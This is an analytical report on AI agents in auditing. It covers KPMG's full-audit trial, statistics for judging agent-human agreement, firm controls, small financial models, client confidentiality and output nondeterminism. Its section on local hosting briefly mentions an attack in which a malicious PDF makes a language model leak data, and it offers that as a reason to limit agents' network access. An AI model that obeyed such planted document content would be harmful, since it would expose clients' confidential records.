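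The rubrics also do not measure how easy a workpaper is to read. The auditors found that agents wrote too much about how they reached an answer and not enough about what the evidence showed. The agents also often used sentence fragments and formatted cells badly. Auditing standards require a record that an experienced outsider can understand, so a workpaper with every graded cell correct might still need rewriting before it goes into the audit file.

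## KPMG's trial of AI agents on a full company audit

In 2026, KPMG's UK firm tried AI agents on every stage of a real audit, whereas FinancialAuditBench tests agents on one workpaper at a time from fictional companies. The *Financial Times* revealed the trial in November. Nearly all public information about it comes from Cath Burnet, KPMG UK's head of audit.

The company was an unnamed member of the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies listed in London. KPMG's auditors did the ordinary audit while more than 100 agents worked through the same accounts. KPMG did not use the agents' work to sign off the accounts, according to Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*.

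### What the agents and the staff did

Two partners, a director, senior managers and junior accountants built the system in four months and operated it (Umesh, 2026, *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company*). The agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings. Staff set the agents' objectives, gave them information about the company and material from previous audits, and reviewed their work. People also signed off on the results (Kobie, 2026, *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*).

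Ingham (2026), in *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans*, mentions "dozens" of agents, while the other reports give 100 or more. The difference hardly matters, because the number of agents is a poor measure of what a system can do. One firm might give all of Marlow's receivables work to a single agent, and another might divide it among ten.

The table sets out KPMG's main claims and the information an outsider would need to check them.

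| KPMG's claim | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| The agents' results agreed with the ordinary audit "in most cases" | The number of results compared, and what counted as agreement |
| The agents went deeper in some areas and asked "better questions" | The questions, and what the auditors found by following them up |
| A person stepped in when an agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents | A list of all the interventions and their causes |
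| The system logs every interaction with a timestamp | The logs |
| Agents could save time | The hours each team spent, including review |

KPMG does not appear to have published any of this information. Because the company is unnamed, outsiders also cannot check whether it later corrects its accounts.

The one failure KPMG described is hard to assess. If the agent reported that it could not match the regulations to the documents, it did what a careful junior auditor would do. But if it reported a wrong match that a reviewer happened to notice, there may have been others that nobody noticed.

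Burnet said the agents gave "deeper insights" because they could take in large datasets much faster than people. She also said AI lets auditors test every transaction instead of a sample, which she compared to putting a net right across a river. But an agent that tests everything can still misread a document or accept a forged one. Whether the agents asked "better questions" is also a matter of opinion until somebody measures what the questions led to. Three hundred questions about rounding differences would only waste the auditors' time, but asking why Marlow had recorded December sales for pumps that left in January would lead to $700,000 of corrections.

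### The figures that are missing

To judge whether the agents were reliable, an outsider would need at least:

- the number and size of the misstatements in the accounts, and how many each team missed
- the number of false alarms the agents raised
- the number of times staff corrected the agents or took over from them
- the hours staff spent supervising and reviewing the agents, compared with the hours in the ordinary audit
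- how often the agents reached the same conclusion when they repeated a test

The press reports contain none of these figures.

Reviewer hours matter because checking and correcting the agents' work can use up much of the time they save, as it can with a single workpaper. KPMG's trial also had two partners and a director working on the system, probably far more senior attention than an agent would get in routine use. KPMG said there were opportunities to save time but declined to say whether clients would pay lower fees.

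### What a parallel run can show

In a parallel run, a firm carries out its usual procedure and a new one on the same work, then compares the results. This is a sensible way to test an audit tool because the audit opinion does not depend on the tool. It also uses real client files, whose gaps and inconsistencies can only be imitated in files for an invented company.

The most useful results are the disagreements between the agents and the human team. If the agents conclude that Marlow's warranty provision is $1 million too low, and the human team has accepted the figure, someone can go back to the evidence and find out which conclusion was right. If the firm does this for every disagreement, it learns about the weaknesses of both methods.

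Agreement is weaker evidence, because both teams can be wrong. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of missing a material misstatement. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. But if the same forged delivery note would fool both teams, both could miss it close to 10% of the time, and this would count as a success in the comparison. KPMG's agents also received information from previous audits. Human auditors use last year's file too, so this is realistic, but it makes shared mistakes more likely. If last year's team had accepted the wrong useful life for a machine, both of this year's teams might repeat the error.

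A high rate of agreement can also mean very little when the accounts are mostly right. Suppose the two teams at Marlow each reach 200 conclusions, and the human team finds a misstatement in four cases. A system that never found a misstatement would still agree with the human team on the other 196, or 98%. Agreement "in most cases" therefore doesn't show whether the system can find misstatements.

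Even a perfect score on the misstatements is weak evidence if there are only a few. If an agent finds all three misstatements in an audit, its true miss rate could still be as high as 63%, because an agent that finds each one 37% of the time would find all three about 5% of the time (0.37³). If it finds 60 out of 60, the same reasoning puts the miss rate below about 5%, but that would take 20 audits at three misstatements per audit. The calculation also assumes that the misses are independent, and it leaves out any misstatement that both teams missed.

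There is a way to estimate how many both teams missed, which biologists use to count animals. If the human team finds *h* misstatements, the agents find *a*, and *m* of them are the same, then

estimated total = *h* × *a* ÷ *m*

Suppose the human team finds 10 misstatements, the agents find 12, and 8 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 15. Together the teams have found 14, so they have probably missed about one. The formula works only if the teams search independently and somebody has confirmed that every item is a real misstatement. If both teams tend to find the easy errors and miss the hidden ones, the overlap will be large and the estimate too low. An audit firm should therefore treat the result as a minimum.

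Planting errors would be a more direct test. A firm could copy the client's files, insert misstatements and count how many the agents find, much as Wang, Liu and colleagues did with published financial statements. It could also run the agents on old audits in which an error came to light after the audit opinion. Both methods test the agents on known misstatements, which an ordinary audit may not provide.

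### Plans for more audits

KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits. Stenlund (2026) reports in *KPMG testade AI som revisor* that the firm's long-term aim is to offer AI-based audits to clients, but the technology cannot yet handle thousands of audits. Burnet also said that few companies have clean enough data for agents to work on a large scale.

The quality of the company's data affects how far the trial's results generalise. If KPMG chose a company with well-organised records, the agents might do much worse at one that keeps half its contracts as scans in shared folders. Twenty audits would be a much better test, provided that KPMG includes companies with disorganised records and decides in advance what counts as a miss or a false alarm.

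KPMG was already planning another pilot before the trial became public. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026) reported in April that the firm would try "orchestration agents", which choose other AI tools for a task and start the next steps themselves. KPMG planned to use them on revenue and on physical assets, such as equipment and warehouses. Revenue is one of the areas where agents failed most often in FinancialAuditBench, so a pilot there could be very informative if KPMG published its error rates.

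### Concerns about independence and accuracy

The FRC published its guidance on independence in the same week as the news of KPMG's trial. The guidance does not ban AI or add requirements, but it is directly relevant to agents that examine a company in more depth than the audit requires. Wraight reports that the risk to independence arises when the work behind an insight is not part of the audit.

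Suppose KPMG's agents found that Marlow could save money by changing suppliers. If the auditors told Marlow, they might seem to be demonstrating their software to win other work from the company, which the FRC calls a self-interest threat. If Marlow came to depend on such advice, the auditors could effectively be helping to run the company they were auditing.

Mark Babington, the FRC's executive director of regulatory standards, told the *Financial Times* that auditors remain responsible for explaining and verifying a machine's output. Doing so for more than 100 agents could be a lot of work. A log of every interaction lets a reviewer trace how an agent reached its conclusion, but the log may be too long to read in full, and even a complete log doesn't ensure that the agent ran the right test.

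In an Accounting Times article on a similar project at PwC Australia, a commentator warned that AI chat tools are not always accurate and that errors in an audit can have serious consequences. The commentator also argued that auditors who have seen hundreds of companies' accounts can make connections that AI cannot. The benchmark results strongly support the warning about errors. The claim about connections is less certain, since Burnet says the agents sometimes asked better questions than her staff.

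Burnet responds to such concerns by saying that people will stay in charge. "I don't think AI will ever run an audit," she told Ingham, and she said the trial had strengthened her view that auditors need technical knowledge, an understanding of the business and professional judgment. KPMG calls its approach "AI-enabled, human assured". This makes clear who is responsible, but KPMG would need to report how many errors remained after review to show whether the reviewers catch the agents' mistakes.

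### The controls that PwC and EY describe

Andy Hammond, PwC's global assurance leader, told the *Financial Times* that PwC has also run AI through the full audit process in parallel with its own staff. EY has gone further in everyday use. In April, EY (2026) announced that it was building agents into the software its 130,000 assurance staff use on 160,000 audits. It said this immediately put AI into all phases of the audit, but it expects the system to support all audit activities only by 2028.

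| Control | PwC | EY |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | A governance process and many pilots | A long period of testing and piloting |
| Tools and information | Builds its own agents and controls the data that goes into them | Agents run in the firm's audit platform, with continuously updated guidance |
| People | Professionals direct, supervise and review the work | Human judgment and scepticism keep their "fundamental role" |
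| Monitoring | Daily metrics and a record of what a tool did | Little public detail |

The details about PwC come from CFO Brew's *How AI is reshaping the audit* and PwC's own page, *Experience beyond numbers*. Accounting Today's *EY embeds AI agents into audits* adds that EY built its system with Microsoft's cloud and data software.

These controls broadly follow the FRC's advice on certification, limited release and human review. PwC's daily monitoring is the most specific, and it makes sense for software whose answers can change with the wording of a question. But its value depends on what PwC measures. To detect that a tool had started to misread credit notes, for example, PwC would have to run it regularly on documents for which it already knows the right answers. Tracking how many auditors use the tool, or how quickly it responds, would not reveal the problem.

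EY's scale makes monitoring especially important, because a fault that affected one audit in a thousand would affect 160 audits. But its scale also lets EY collect evidence about errors much faster than KPMG can from one company.

Outsiders cannot tell from these descriptions how well the controls work. In an investigation, however, the law firm DAC Beachcroft advises that the regulator, the FRC, will expect to see the audit firm's records of testing and review.

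### Fabricated references in other work by large firms

Large accounting firms have published work containing AI errors, although the best-known cases are not audits. In 2025, under a consulting contract worth about A$440,000, Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a report to the country's employment department on the computer system that penalises people receiving unemployment benefits. The report cited academic works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after the department published the report. Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong and repaid part of its fee. In the corrected version, it disclosed that it had used GPT-4o for some of the work.

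KPMG had a similar problem in June 2026 with its own report about AI agents. A large share of the report's references were flawed, according to *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* (Ward-Brennan, 2026). The KPMG report was not an audit either, so its errors don't show how often agents make mistakes in audit work.

In both cases, somebody should have opened each cited source before the firm released the report and confirmed that it existed and supported the text. This simple check takes time but very little expertise, and Rudge did it from outside the firm. Both firms had plenty of people qualified to do it, so a general promise of human review is a weak safeguard unless a named person has to open the sources and record having done so. The equivalent check in an audit is to open the invoice or delivery note that an agent cites.

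## How accurate small models are on financial documents

An audit firm that wants to keep client data on its own hardware can use a small model or a large open-weight one. A small model runs on one workstation or ordinary server. A large open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters, typically needs one or more servers with eight data-centre graphics processors each. Developers host frontier models, such as GPT-6 Astra, themselves.

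On short calculations from a given page, the best small models score roughly four to ten percentage points below hosted ones. They fall further behind when they have to find every relevant figure. In Spörer's test of twenty models on annual reports, the large open-weight models Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5 came third and fourth, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but a model with about a hundredth of their parameters might do much worse.

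### Small models alone, with tools and in teams

In *Rethinking Scale*, Wang and Brorsson (2026) tested 27 small open-weight models on 20 public financial datasets, including FinQA and TAT-QA. The tasks included answering questions, summarising and predicting bankruptcies. Each model answered 50 questions from each dataset in three set-ups.

In the first setup, the model answered the question directly. In the second, it worked as an agent that could use a calculator, search Wikipedia or search the web. It decided what to do, called a tool, read the result and repeated this for up to five turns. In the third, a supervisor agent passed the question to one of three specialist agents and used the reply to give the final answer.

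| | Model alone | One agent with tools | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a valid response | 99.7% | 79.9% | 72.0% |
| Quality relative to the model alone | 0 | 4.85 | 0.36 |
| Average time per question | 12.4 seconds | 23.3 seconds | 22.8 seconds |
| Tokens per question | 2,356 | 8,040 | 14,618 |
| Energy per question, relative to the model alone | 1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The quality figures are not accuracy scores, and the paper gives no average accuracy. For each dataset, Wang and Brorsson calculated

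relative gain = (agent's score − score of the model alone) ÷ score of the model alone

and then averaged the gains. A rise from 2% to 20% counts as 9, while a rise from 60% to 66% counts as only 0.1. A few datasets on which the models did very badly alone can therefore dominate the average. Taken literally, 4.85 is a gain of 485%, which is only possible if some of the original scores were below about 17%. The result suggests that one agent did better than several, but not how often either was right.

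The agents also failed to give a valid response much more often. If Marlow's auditors asked a single agent about 1,000 invoices, they could expect no usable answer for about 200. If the model alone would get half of all the questions right, the agent would have to be right on about 63% of the questions it completed to match it. Some agents ran out of room for text because their reasoning and tool results were too long. In the multi-agent system, the supervisor often failed to hand over the question. Wang and Brorsson suggest returning to the model alone when an agent fails, which is sensible if the firm records which set-up produced each answer.

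The table compares energy per question, calculated as energy per token times tokens per question. Agents used less energy per token, but so many more tokens that each question took nearly twice as much energy. The paper gives energy per token in millijoules, which would mean the hardware drew about a third of a watt. Joules are more plausible, and the ratios are the same either way.

An agent did well at answering questions and summarising, but a model alone was often as good or better at labelling names or judging the tone of a text. With only 50 questions per dataset, a single model's score has a margin of error of up to 14 points either way. The study included no large open-weight or frontier models, so it does not measure how far small models are from the best.

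### Worked solutions and calculation by software

A firm can also train a small model for a particular kind of question, usually starting by fine-tuning it on worked solutions. For the depreciation on Marlow's $800,000 machine, a training example might list the cost and the eight-year life, give the equation 800,000 ÷ 8, and end with $100,000. Training makes the model more likely to produce this text, so it learns to lay out its answers to similar questions in the same way.

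In *TAT-LLM*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on answers from FinQA, TAT-QA and a related dataset. They turned each answer into a table with separate rows for the relevant figures, the equation and the answer. An ordinary program then calculated the equation, and they used its result in place of the model's.

| Model | FinQA | TAT-QA |
|---|---|---|
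| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, without fine-tuning | 15.4% | 37.2% |
| TAT-LLM, 7 billion, doing its own arithmetic | 48.5% | 58.7% |
| TAT-LLM, 7 billion, with the program | 65.1% | 76.5% |
| TAT-LLM, 70 billion, with the program | 76.8% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4 | 63.9% | 71.9% |

The program added about 17 points for the 7-billion-parameter model but only 5 to 7 for the 70-billion one, which made fewer arithmetic mistakes. Small models therefore gain more when software does the calculation.

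TAT-LLM, the small model, beat GPT-4, but the comparison was uneven. TAT-LLM had trained on thousands of questions from the same datasets and used a program for the arithmetic, while GPT-4 had neither advantage. Without the program, TAT-LLM lost to GPT-4 on both tests. Even with it, TAT-LLM led on FinQA by only about 14 questions out of 1,147. On TAT-QA, however, the scoring favoured GPT-4 by treating its choice of scale as always correct.

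### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model tries questions itself and the training rewards its better attempts. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Fin-R1*, combined the two methods:

1. DeepSeek-R1 wrote solutions to financial questions, and another large model helped remove those with wrong answers or poor reasoning. This left 60,091 examples.
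2. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on these examples.
3. The fine-tuned model then answered each practice question several times. An attempt earned one point for following the required format and another if a grading model judged the answer correct.
4. The training made attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The last step uses this formula:

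advantage = (reward − average reward for the question) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the depreciation question, all in the right format, but only one gives $100,000. The rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 1. The correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. If all four attempts were right, or all four were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

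The practice questions therefore need to be hard but solvable, and their answers must be easy to check. In *Unlocking Data Value in Finance*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose questions that their fine-tuned model usually got wrong and whose answers were shorter than 16 tokens.

Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's FinQA score from 60% to 73%, and then reinforcement learning raised it to 76%. Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning reached only 62.1% and often produced incoherent text. The fine-tuned version could go wrong at the last step. In one example, it correctly divided a share price of 40 yuan by earnings of 4 yuan per share to get 10, then gave 100 as its final answer.

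After training, Fin-R1 beat DeepSeek-R1 on FinQA (76% to 71%), although DeepSeek-R1 is almost 100 times larger and generated the solutions Fin-R1 was trained on. DeepSeek-R1 averaged higher across five financial tests, 78.2% to 75.2%. On one of the five, Fin-R1 scored 81%, down from 85% for its base model.

Liu and colleagues did not report a TAT-QA score, but Cao and colleagues later tested Fin-R1 on both datasets. It scored 67.7% on FinQA, about 3 points above Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 64.6%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a 16-point gain. On TAT-QA it scored 80.0%, slightly below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 81.5%. Cao and colleagues were presenting a rival model, and different prompts or grading may explain some of the difference between the two studies. A firm considering a finance-tuned model should therefore test it against the original model on its own documents.

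### The gap between small and frontier models

*FINESSE-Bench* (2026) gives more recent scores for hosted models on both datasets. The table combines these with results from the other two studies, but only scores from the same study are directly comparable.

| Model | Kind | FinQA | TAT-QA | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 | Small, finance-tuned | 67.7% | 80.0% | Cao and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | Small | 72.2% | 87.1% | Cao and colleagues |
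| ODA-Fin-RL-8B | Small, finance-tuned | 73.3% | 89.3% | Cao and colleagues |
| GPT-5 mini | Hosted, below the frontier | 77.6% | 92.9% | Cao and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Large open-weight | 71.0% | Not reported | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Hosted | 80.3% | 94.2% | *FINESSE-Bench* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hosted | 82.7% | 95.9% | *FINESSE-Bench* |

Qwen3-8B, a newer general model, beat Fin-R1 on both datasets without any financial training. Cao and colleagues specialised Qwen3-8B for finance to make ODA-Fin-RL-8B, which scored only about one point higher on FinQA and two points higher on TAT-QA. Replacing an old small model with a newer one may therefore help more than fine-tuning it, and takes much less work.

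The gap in FinQA scores probably understates the real difference. Some of the reference answers are wrong, which holds down the strongest models' scores. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are also no longer the best hosted models.

*FinGREAT* (2026) compares newer hosted models with small and medium-sized open-weight ones on one financial classification task. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 92.8%, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B scored 78.7%, making about three times as many mistakes. GPT-6 Luna, also a hosted model, scored 79.3%, slightly above Qwen3.5-9B. The older small model Llama-3.1-8B scored only 52.8%, so the choice of small model also matters a great deal.

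Large open-weight models can also trail closed models on work that takes many steps. When the testing company Artificial Analysis had agents do analysts' work, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, scored 39%, 15 points below the best closed model.

### Naming a concept but missing its figures

Auditors often need every figure that belongs to a category. If the auditors ask the model to list all of Marlow's borrowings and it leaves out one loan, the total will be too low even if every listed figure is right.

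Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recognition Is Not Grounding*, tested models on the 2025 reports of 90 companies, 30 each in English, French and Greek. In one task, the model saw marked figures from reports in all three languages and chose which of four accounting concepts they shared. In another, it was given the concept and had to find all the matching figures in the same extracts. On average, about 8 of the 41 numbered figures were correct answers.

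The second column below shows how often a model missed at least one figure for a concept it had recognised. The last two columns show the share of the correct figures that the model found for those concepts.

| Model | Concepts recognised | Missed a figure | Found in English | Found in Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 | 82.7% | 71.7% | 70.7% | 47.7% |
| Fin-o1-8B | 87.3% | 57.4% | 69.5% | 55.9% |
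| ODA-Fin-RL-8B | 90.6% | 46.2% | 74.0% | 63.2% |
| Plutus-8B | 77.5% | 85.1% | 24.8% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, not finance-tuned | 94.2% | 49.3% | 75.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, larger open-weight | 99.0% | 26.6% | 79.6% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, hosted | 97.3% | 29.0% | 82.1% | 80.3% |

The first four are finance-tuned small models. The best of them, ODA-Fin-RL-8B, missed a figure for nearly half the concepts it recognised. The larger models did better but still missed figures for more than a quarter. The hosted models in this test were cheaper ones with their reasoning switched off, so the strongest models might do better.

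All four finance-tuned models were worse at recognising concepts than the models they started from, but Fin-R1 was better at finding the figures and ODA-Fin-RL-8B was slightly better. Plutus-8B, trained for Greek finance, often gave no usable answer.

All four finance-tuned models found a smaller share of the figures in Greek reports than in English ones. The difference was 23 points for Fin-R1 but less than 2 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The Greek and English reports came from different companies, so some of the difference may be due to the reports themselves. A firm auditing a Greek subsidiary would still need to test a model on Greek documents before relying on it.

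### Why good scores may not carry over

A model trained on thousands of short tables with one question each may learn patterns that work only there. It may rely on the answer being on the page or the latest year being in the first column. Marlow's asset list might have the columns in reverse order, or put additions and disposals in separate files. FinQA scores would not show how the model handles either case.

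Many small models learn to produce the right format before they learn to reason well. In *FIND* (2026), people graded models' answers to financial questions in Indian languages. Models of every size followed the format about equally well, scoring roughly 0.7 to 0.8 out of 1. But some models with three or four billion parameters scored as low as 0.1 to 0.2 on understanding the subject or the question, while those with about 30 billion scored 0.9 to 1.0. A reviewer who judges a small model's work by its format could therefore be badly misled.

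Document length is another obstacle. TAT-LLM could take in only 4,096 tokens, so Marlow's 90-page lease would probably be more than ten times too long. Newer small models accept much longer documents, but when software selects the passages they read, they still depend on that search. Across Spörer's twenty models, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 12.0% when the search did not supply enough information, a problem that fine-tuning a model to calculate would not fix.

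A model that does well on one task may not do well on another. In the tests on XBRL errors, the finance-tuned Fin-o1-14B led on one task but scored zero on the other two, possibly because of a limit on answer length.

### Where small models are strongest and weakest

The case for small models is strongest for narrow, repetitive tasks whose results software can check. Suppose Marlow's auditors use one to read the supplier, date and amount from 5,000 purchase invoices, without showing it the ledger. Ordinary software then compares its readings with the ledger entries. If the model misreads an amount, the two will almost always disagree, and the invoice will go to a person. A 5% error rate would mean about 250 unnecessary checks but very few false matches. At two minutes each, the checks might take a day.

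This protection is weaker if the model and Marlow's staff make the same mistake, such as taking the order total instead of the amount billed. The auditors should therefore still check some of the matches by hand.

*Learnware of Language Models* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for using specialised models in this way. The team fine-tuned about 100 models of roughly eight billion parameters for finance, medicine and mathematics. For each of 17 financial tasks, their software chose the model that seemed most suitable. The chosen models averaged 66.6%, compared with 58.4% for the general model Qwen2.5-72B, and did better on 12 of the 17 tasks. They did especially well when the collection included a model trained on similar data. On classifying headlines, for example, the small model scored 95.6% and the larger one 77.8%. A single small model trained on ten datasets together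 did worse than the collection.

The case against small models is strongest when the work requires a long chain of evidence. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error about 82% of the time, compared with about 36% for a model that is right 95% of the time. A small difference in accuracy on single questions can therefore make the weaker model useless for tracing a sale through a contract, several deliveries and a part payment.

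Larger models have also struggled with evidence spread across documents. In *Fin-RATE* (2026), the best models scored 39 points below human experts when comparing companies and 42 points below when following one company over several years. The models had all the relevant passages, so a better search would not have closed the gap. Newer models may do better than these early 2026 results, but the results give little reason to trust a small model with such work.

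Judgement is also hard to train for. Reinforcement learning worked for Fin-R1 because a grader could compare each answer with a known one. There is no short, known answer to whether a loan condition makes Marlow's $300,000 error material. The answer depends on the agreement, the other errors and what lenders would care about. A firm could train a model on auditors' past decisions, but the model would learn their mistakes too.

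### The missing evidence on complete workpapers

FinancialAuditBench, the most direct public test of audit workpapers, has no results for any model known to be small. Wang and Brorsson's 20 datasets do not include workpapers, and neither do FinQA and TAT-QA, so these sources cannot show how often a small model would complete a workpaper correctly.

Small models would probably score low on FinancialAuditBench, since even Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, passed fewer than a third of its attempts. Wang and Brorsson's small-model agents also failed to give a valid response to a fifth of their questions, which were much shorter, although the limit of five turns may have contributed.

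A firm could measure a small model's accuracy by running it on FinancialAuditBench's public tasks. It should also test the model on individual steps of a workpaper, such as extracting invoice amounts, because a model that fails on the whole workpaper may still do one step reliably.

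## Running a model on the audit firm's own hardware

Small models are generally less accurate than the best hosted ones, so audit firms run them on their own hardware for other reasons, usually confidentiality. A firm may also want a model that does not change, output it can reproduce, or a lower price.

### Client data and the duty of confidentiality

The AICPA's Confidential Client Information Rule generally bars its members from disclosing client information without the client's specific consent. Journal of Accountancy's *Accounting ethics in the age of AI* advises accountants to check, before pasting client data into an AI system, whether they need consent and whether a third party could see the data. Some public tools train future models on what users enter, so the data could resurface elsewhere.

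The rule does not forbid hosted models. An AICPA interpretation, as summarised by the training company MY-CPE, lets a firm send client data to an outside provider if a contract requires the provider to keep the data confidential and the firm has reasonable assurance that the provider will do so. Otherwise the firm needs the client's specific consent. The AICPA's tax standards also let firms use hosted tools if they make reasonable efforts to protect the data, according to The Tax Adviser's *Tax ethical standards in data protection and reliance on tools*.

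Data-protection law adds duties for personal information, such as the names and bank details in Marlow's payroll. Journal of Accountancy's *Should I disclose my use of gen AI to clients?* explains that US accounting firms must safeguard such information and take steps to ensure that their service providers do too. State privacy laws and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation may also apply. Svetlana Gadzhieva, writing for the California accountants' body CalCPA, warns that uploading client data to an outside AI platform without consent and a suitable data agreement may breach the AICPA rule.

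When an auditor uses a hosted model, the provider receives the prompt and any document or passage sent with it. An agent can send far more, as FinancialAuditBench shows. Huang and colleagues gave the agents a workspace with no network access, so they could not browse the web or send email, but the models ran on outside servers, which received the text of every file the agents read. Huang and colleagues reached several of the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other providers, so real client data sent to those models would have gone through at least two companies.

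| Set-up | Where the model runs | Outsiders who handle client data |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | The developer's or a reseller's servers | The provider and its suppliers, which may store the text |
| Hosted, with no-retention terms | The same servers | The same companies, but they delete the text after answering |
| Private cloud | Servers in the firm's own cloud account | Usually only the cloud company |
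| Local | The firm's own servers | None in normal use |

A contract with a model provider can ban training on the firm's data, limit how long the provider keeps it and require notice of a breach. No-retention terms reduce the data that a later breach could expose, but they may have exceptions, such as text the provider keeps to investigate misuse. The data still leaves the firm, and the firm can rarely check for itself that the provider deleted it.

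A local model avoids most of these questions, so it is easier to explain to a worried client. Compliance Week's *U.K. regulator urges auditors to explain AI use in audits* reports that companies worry about how auditors' AI tools might use, secure and retain their data. If Marlow refuses to let its auditors send its records to an AI provider, a local model may be the only kind they can use.

Many firms already keep client files with a cloud company, so running a model in the same cloud account may add little risk. Attackers can also break into a local server, for example with a stolen password, and a small firm probably has fewer security specialists than a large cloud company. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) mentions an attack in which a malicious PDF makes a language model leak data without anyone clicking anything. Auditors regularly open PDFs from clients, so even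 a local agent should have no internet access unless it needs it.

Firms also have to protect client data from their own staff. ICAEW says its ethics code now bars improper disclosure to other people within the accountant's firm. If every audit team shares one local search system, a question from the team auditing Marlow's competitor could bring up Marlow's prices. Fine-tuning a shared model on Marlow's contracts creates a similar risk. The Scottish institute ICAS says the duty covers data from collection to destruction, so the firm has to control who can search each client's files, and it has to delete old logs as well as the files.

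### Keeping a certified tool unchanged

Gadzhieva warns that a supplier could replace the model underlying an audit tool between two annual audits without the audit team noticing. If an audit firm certified an invoice-reading tool in June and the supplier replaced its model in November, the firm's test results would come from a model it no longer uses.

With a local model, the firm keeps the model file and decides when to replace it. It also has to keep the prompts, settings and surrounding software the same, because changing any of them can change the output. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, points out that the short names of local models do not identify an exact set of parameters, so the firm can record a hash of the file instead of just the name. A hash is a code that software computes from the file, and it changes if the file does.

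Many hosted providers offer dated versions of their models, such as the version of Claude Sonnet 4 in Khatchadourian's records, which has the date 14 May 2025 in its name. A dated version normally keeps the same parameters until the developer withdraws it, but the developer can still change the software that runs it. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a 2025 incident in which Anthropic traced random anomalies in Claude's output to a fault in the software that selects each word. A firm can check a hosted model for such problems by regularly running the same test documents through it. CalCPA's article also recommends following the supplier's release notes and checking for version changes before each year's audits.

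A firm that never updates its model keeps that model's weaknesses and misses the improvements in newer small models, which can be much better. The firm also has to install security updates, some of which could change the output. Local deployment lets the firm choose when to make changes, but the firm still has to test the tool after each one.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

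A language model gives a probability to every candidate for the next word or word fragment. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice among them. In practice, the same prompt often gives different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable candidate and the answer should stay the same.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

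Servers usually process several requests together in a batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users do not control which batch their request joins. The resulting differences are tiny, though *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that they matter when two candidate words are almost tied, because a change in the last digit can reverse their order. Once one word differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

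Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, measured the effect. The lab asked a 235-billion-parameter model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab changed the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a separate speed test on an 8-billion-parameter model, the change increased the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 to 42 seconds.

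Even a small model's accuracy can change with the hardware it runs on. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models of seven or eight billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one model that reasons at length before answering had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the 12 set-ups. Long reasoning gives small differences in calculation more chances to grow. For a similar-sized model that answers more directly, the standard deviation was under two points. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all the variation, but needs more computing power.

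Running a model locally does not by itself make its output repeatable, but it lets the firm keep the hardware, software and batch size the same, which a customer of a hosted service usually cannot do. Output should also be easier to repeat when the model reads invoices than when it writes long reports, because a date and an amount take only a few tokens.

### The 2025 study of output drift

Khatchadourian and Franco tested five models on three financial tasks. The models answered questions about the annual reports of three large banks, wrote database queries and summarised information for clients. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs. The table shows the share of identical outputs at temperature zero.

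| Model | Where it ran | Report questions | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Locally | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | IBM's cloud | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | IBM's cloud | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | IBM's cloud | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | IBM's cloud | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

At temperature 0.2, the local Qwen model's score on the report questions fell to 56.3%, while its other two scores stayed at 100%. A firm that wants repeatable answers should start by setting the temperature to zero.

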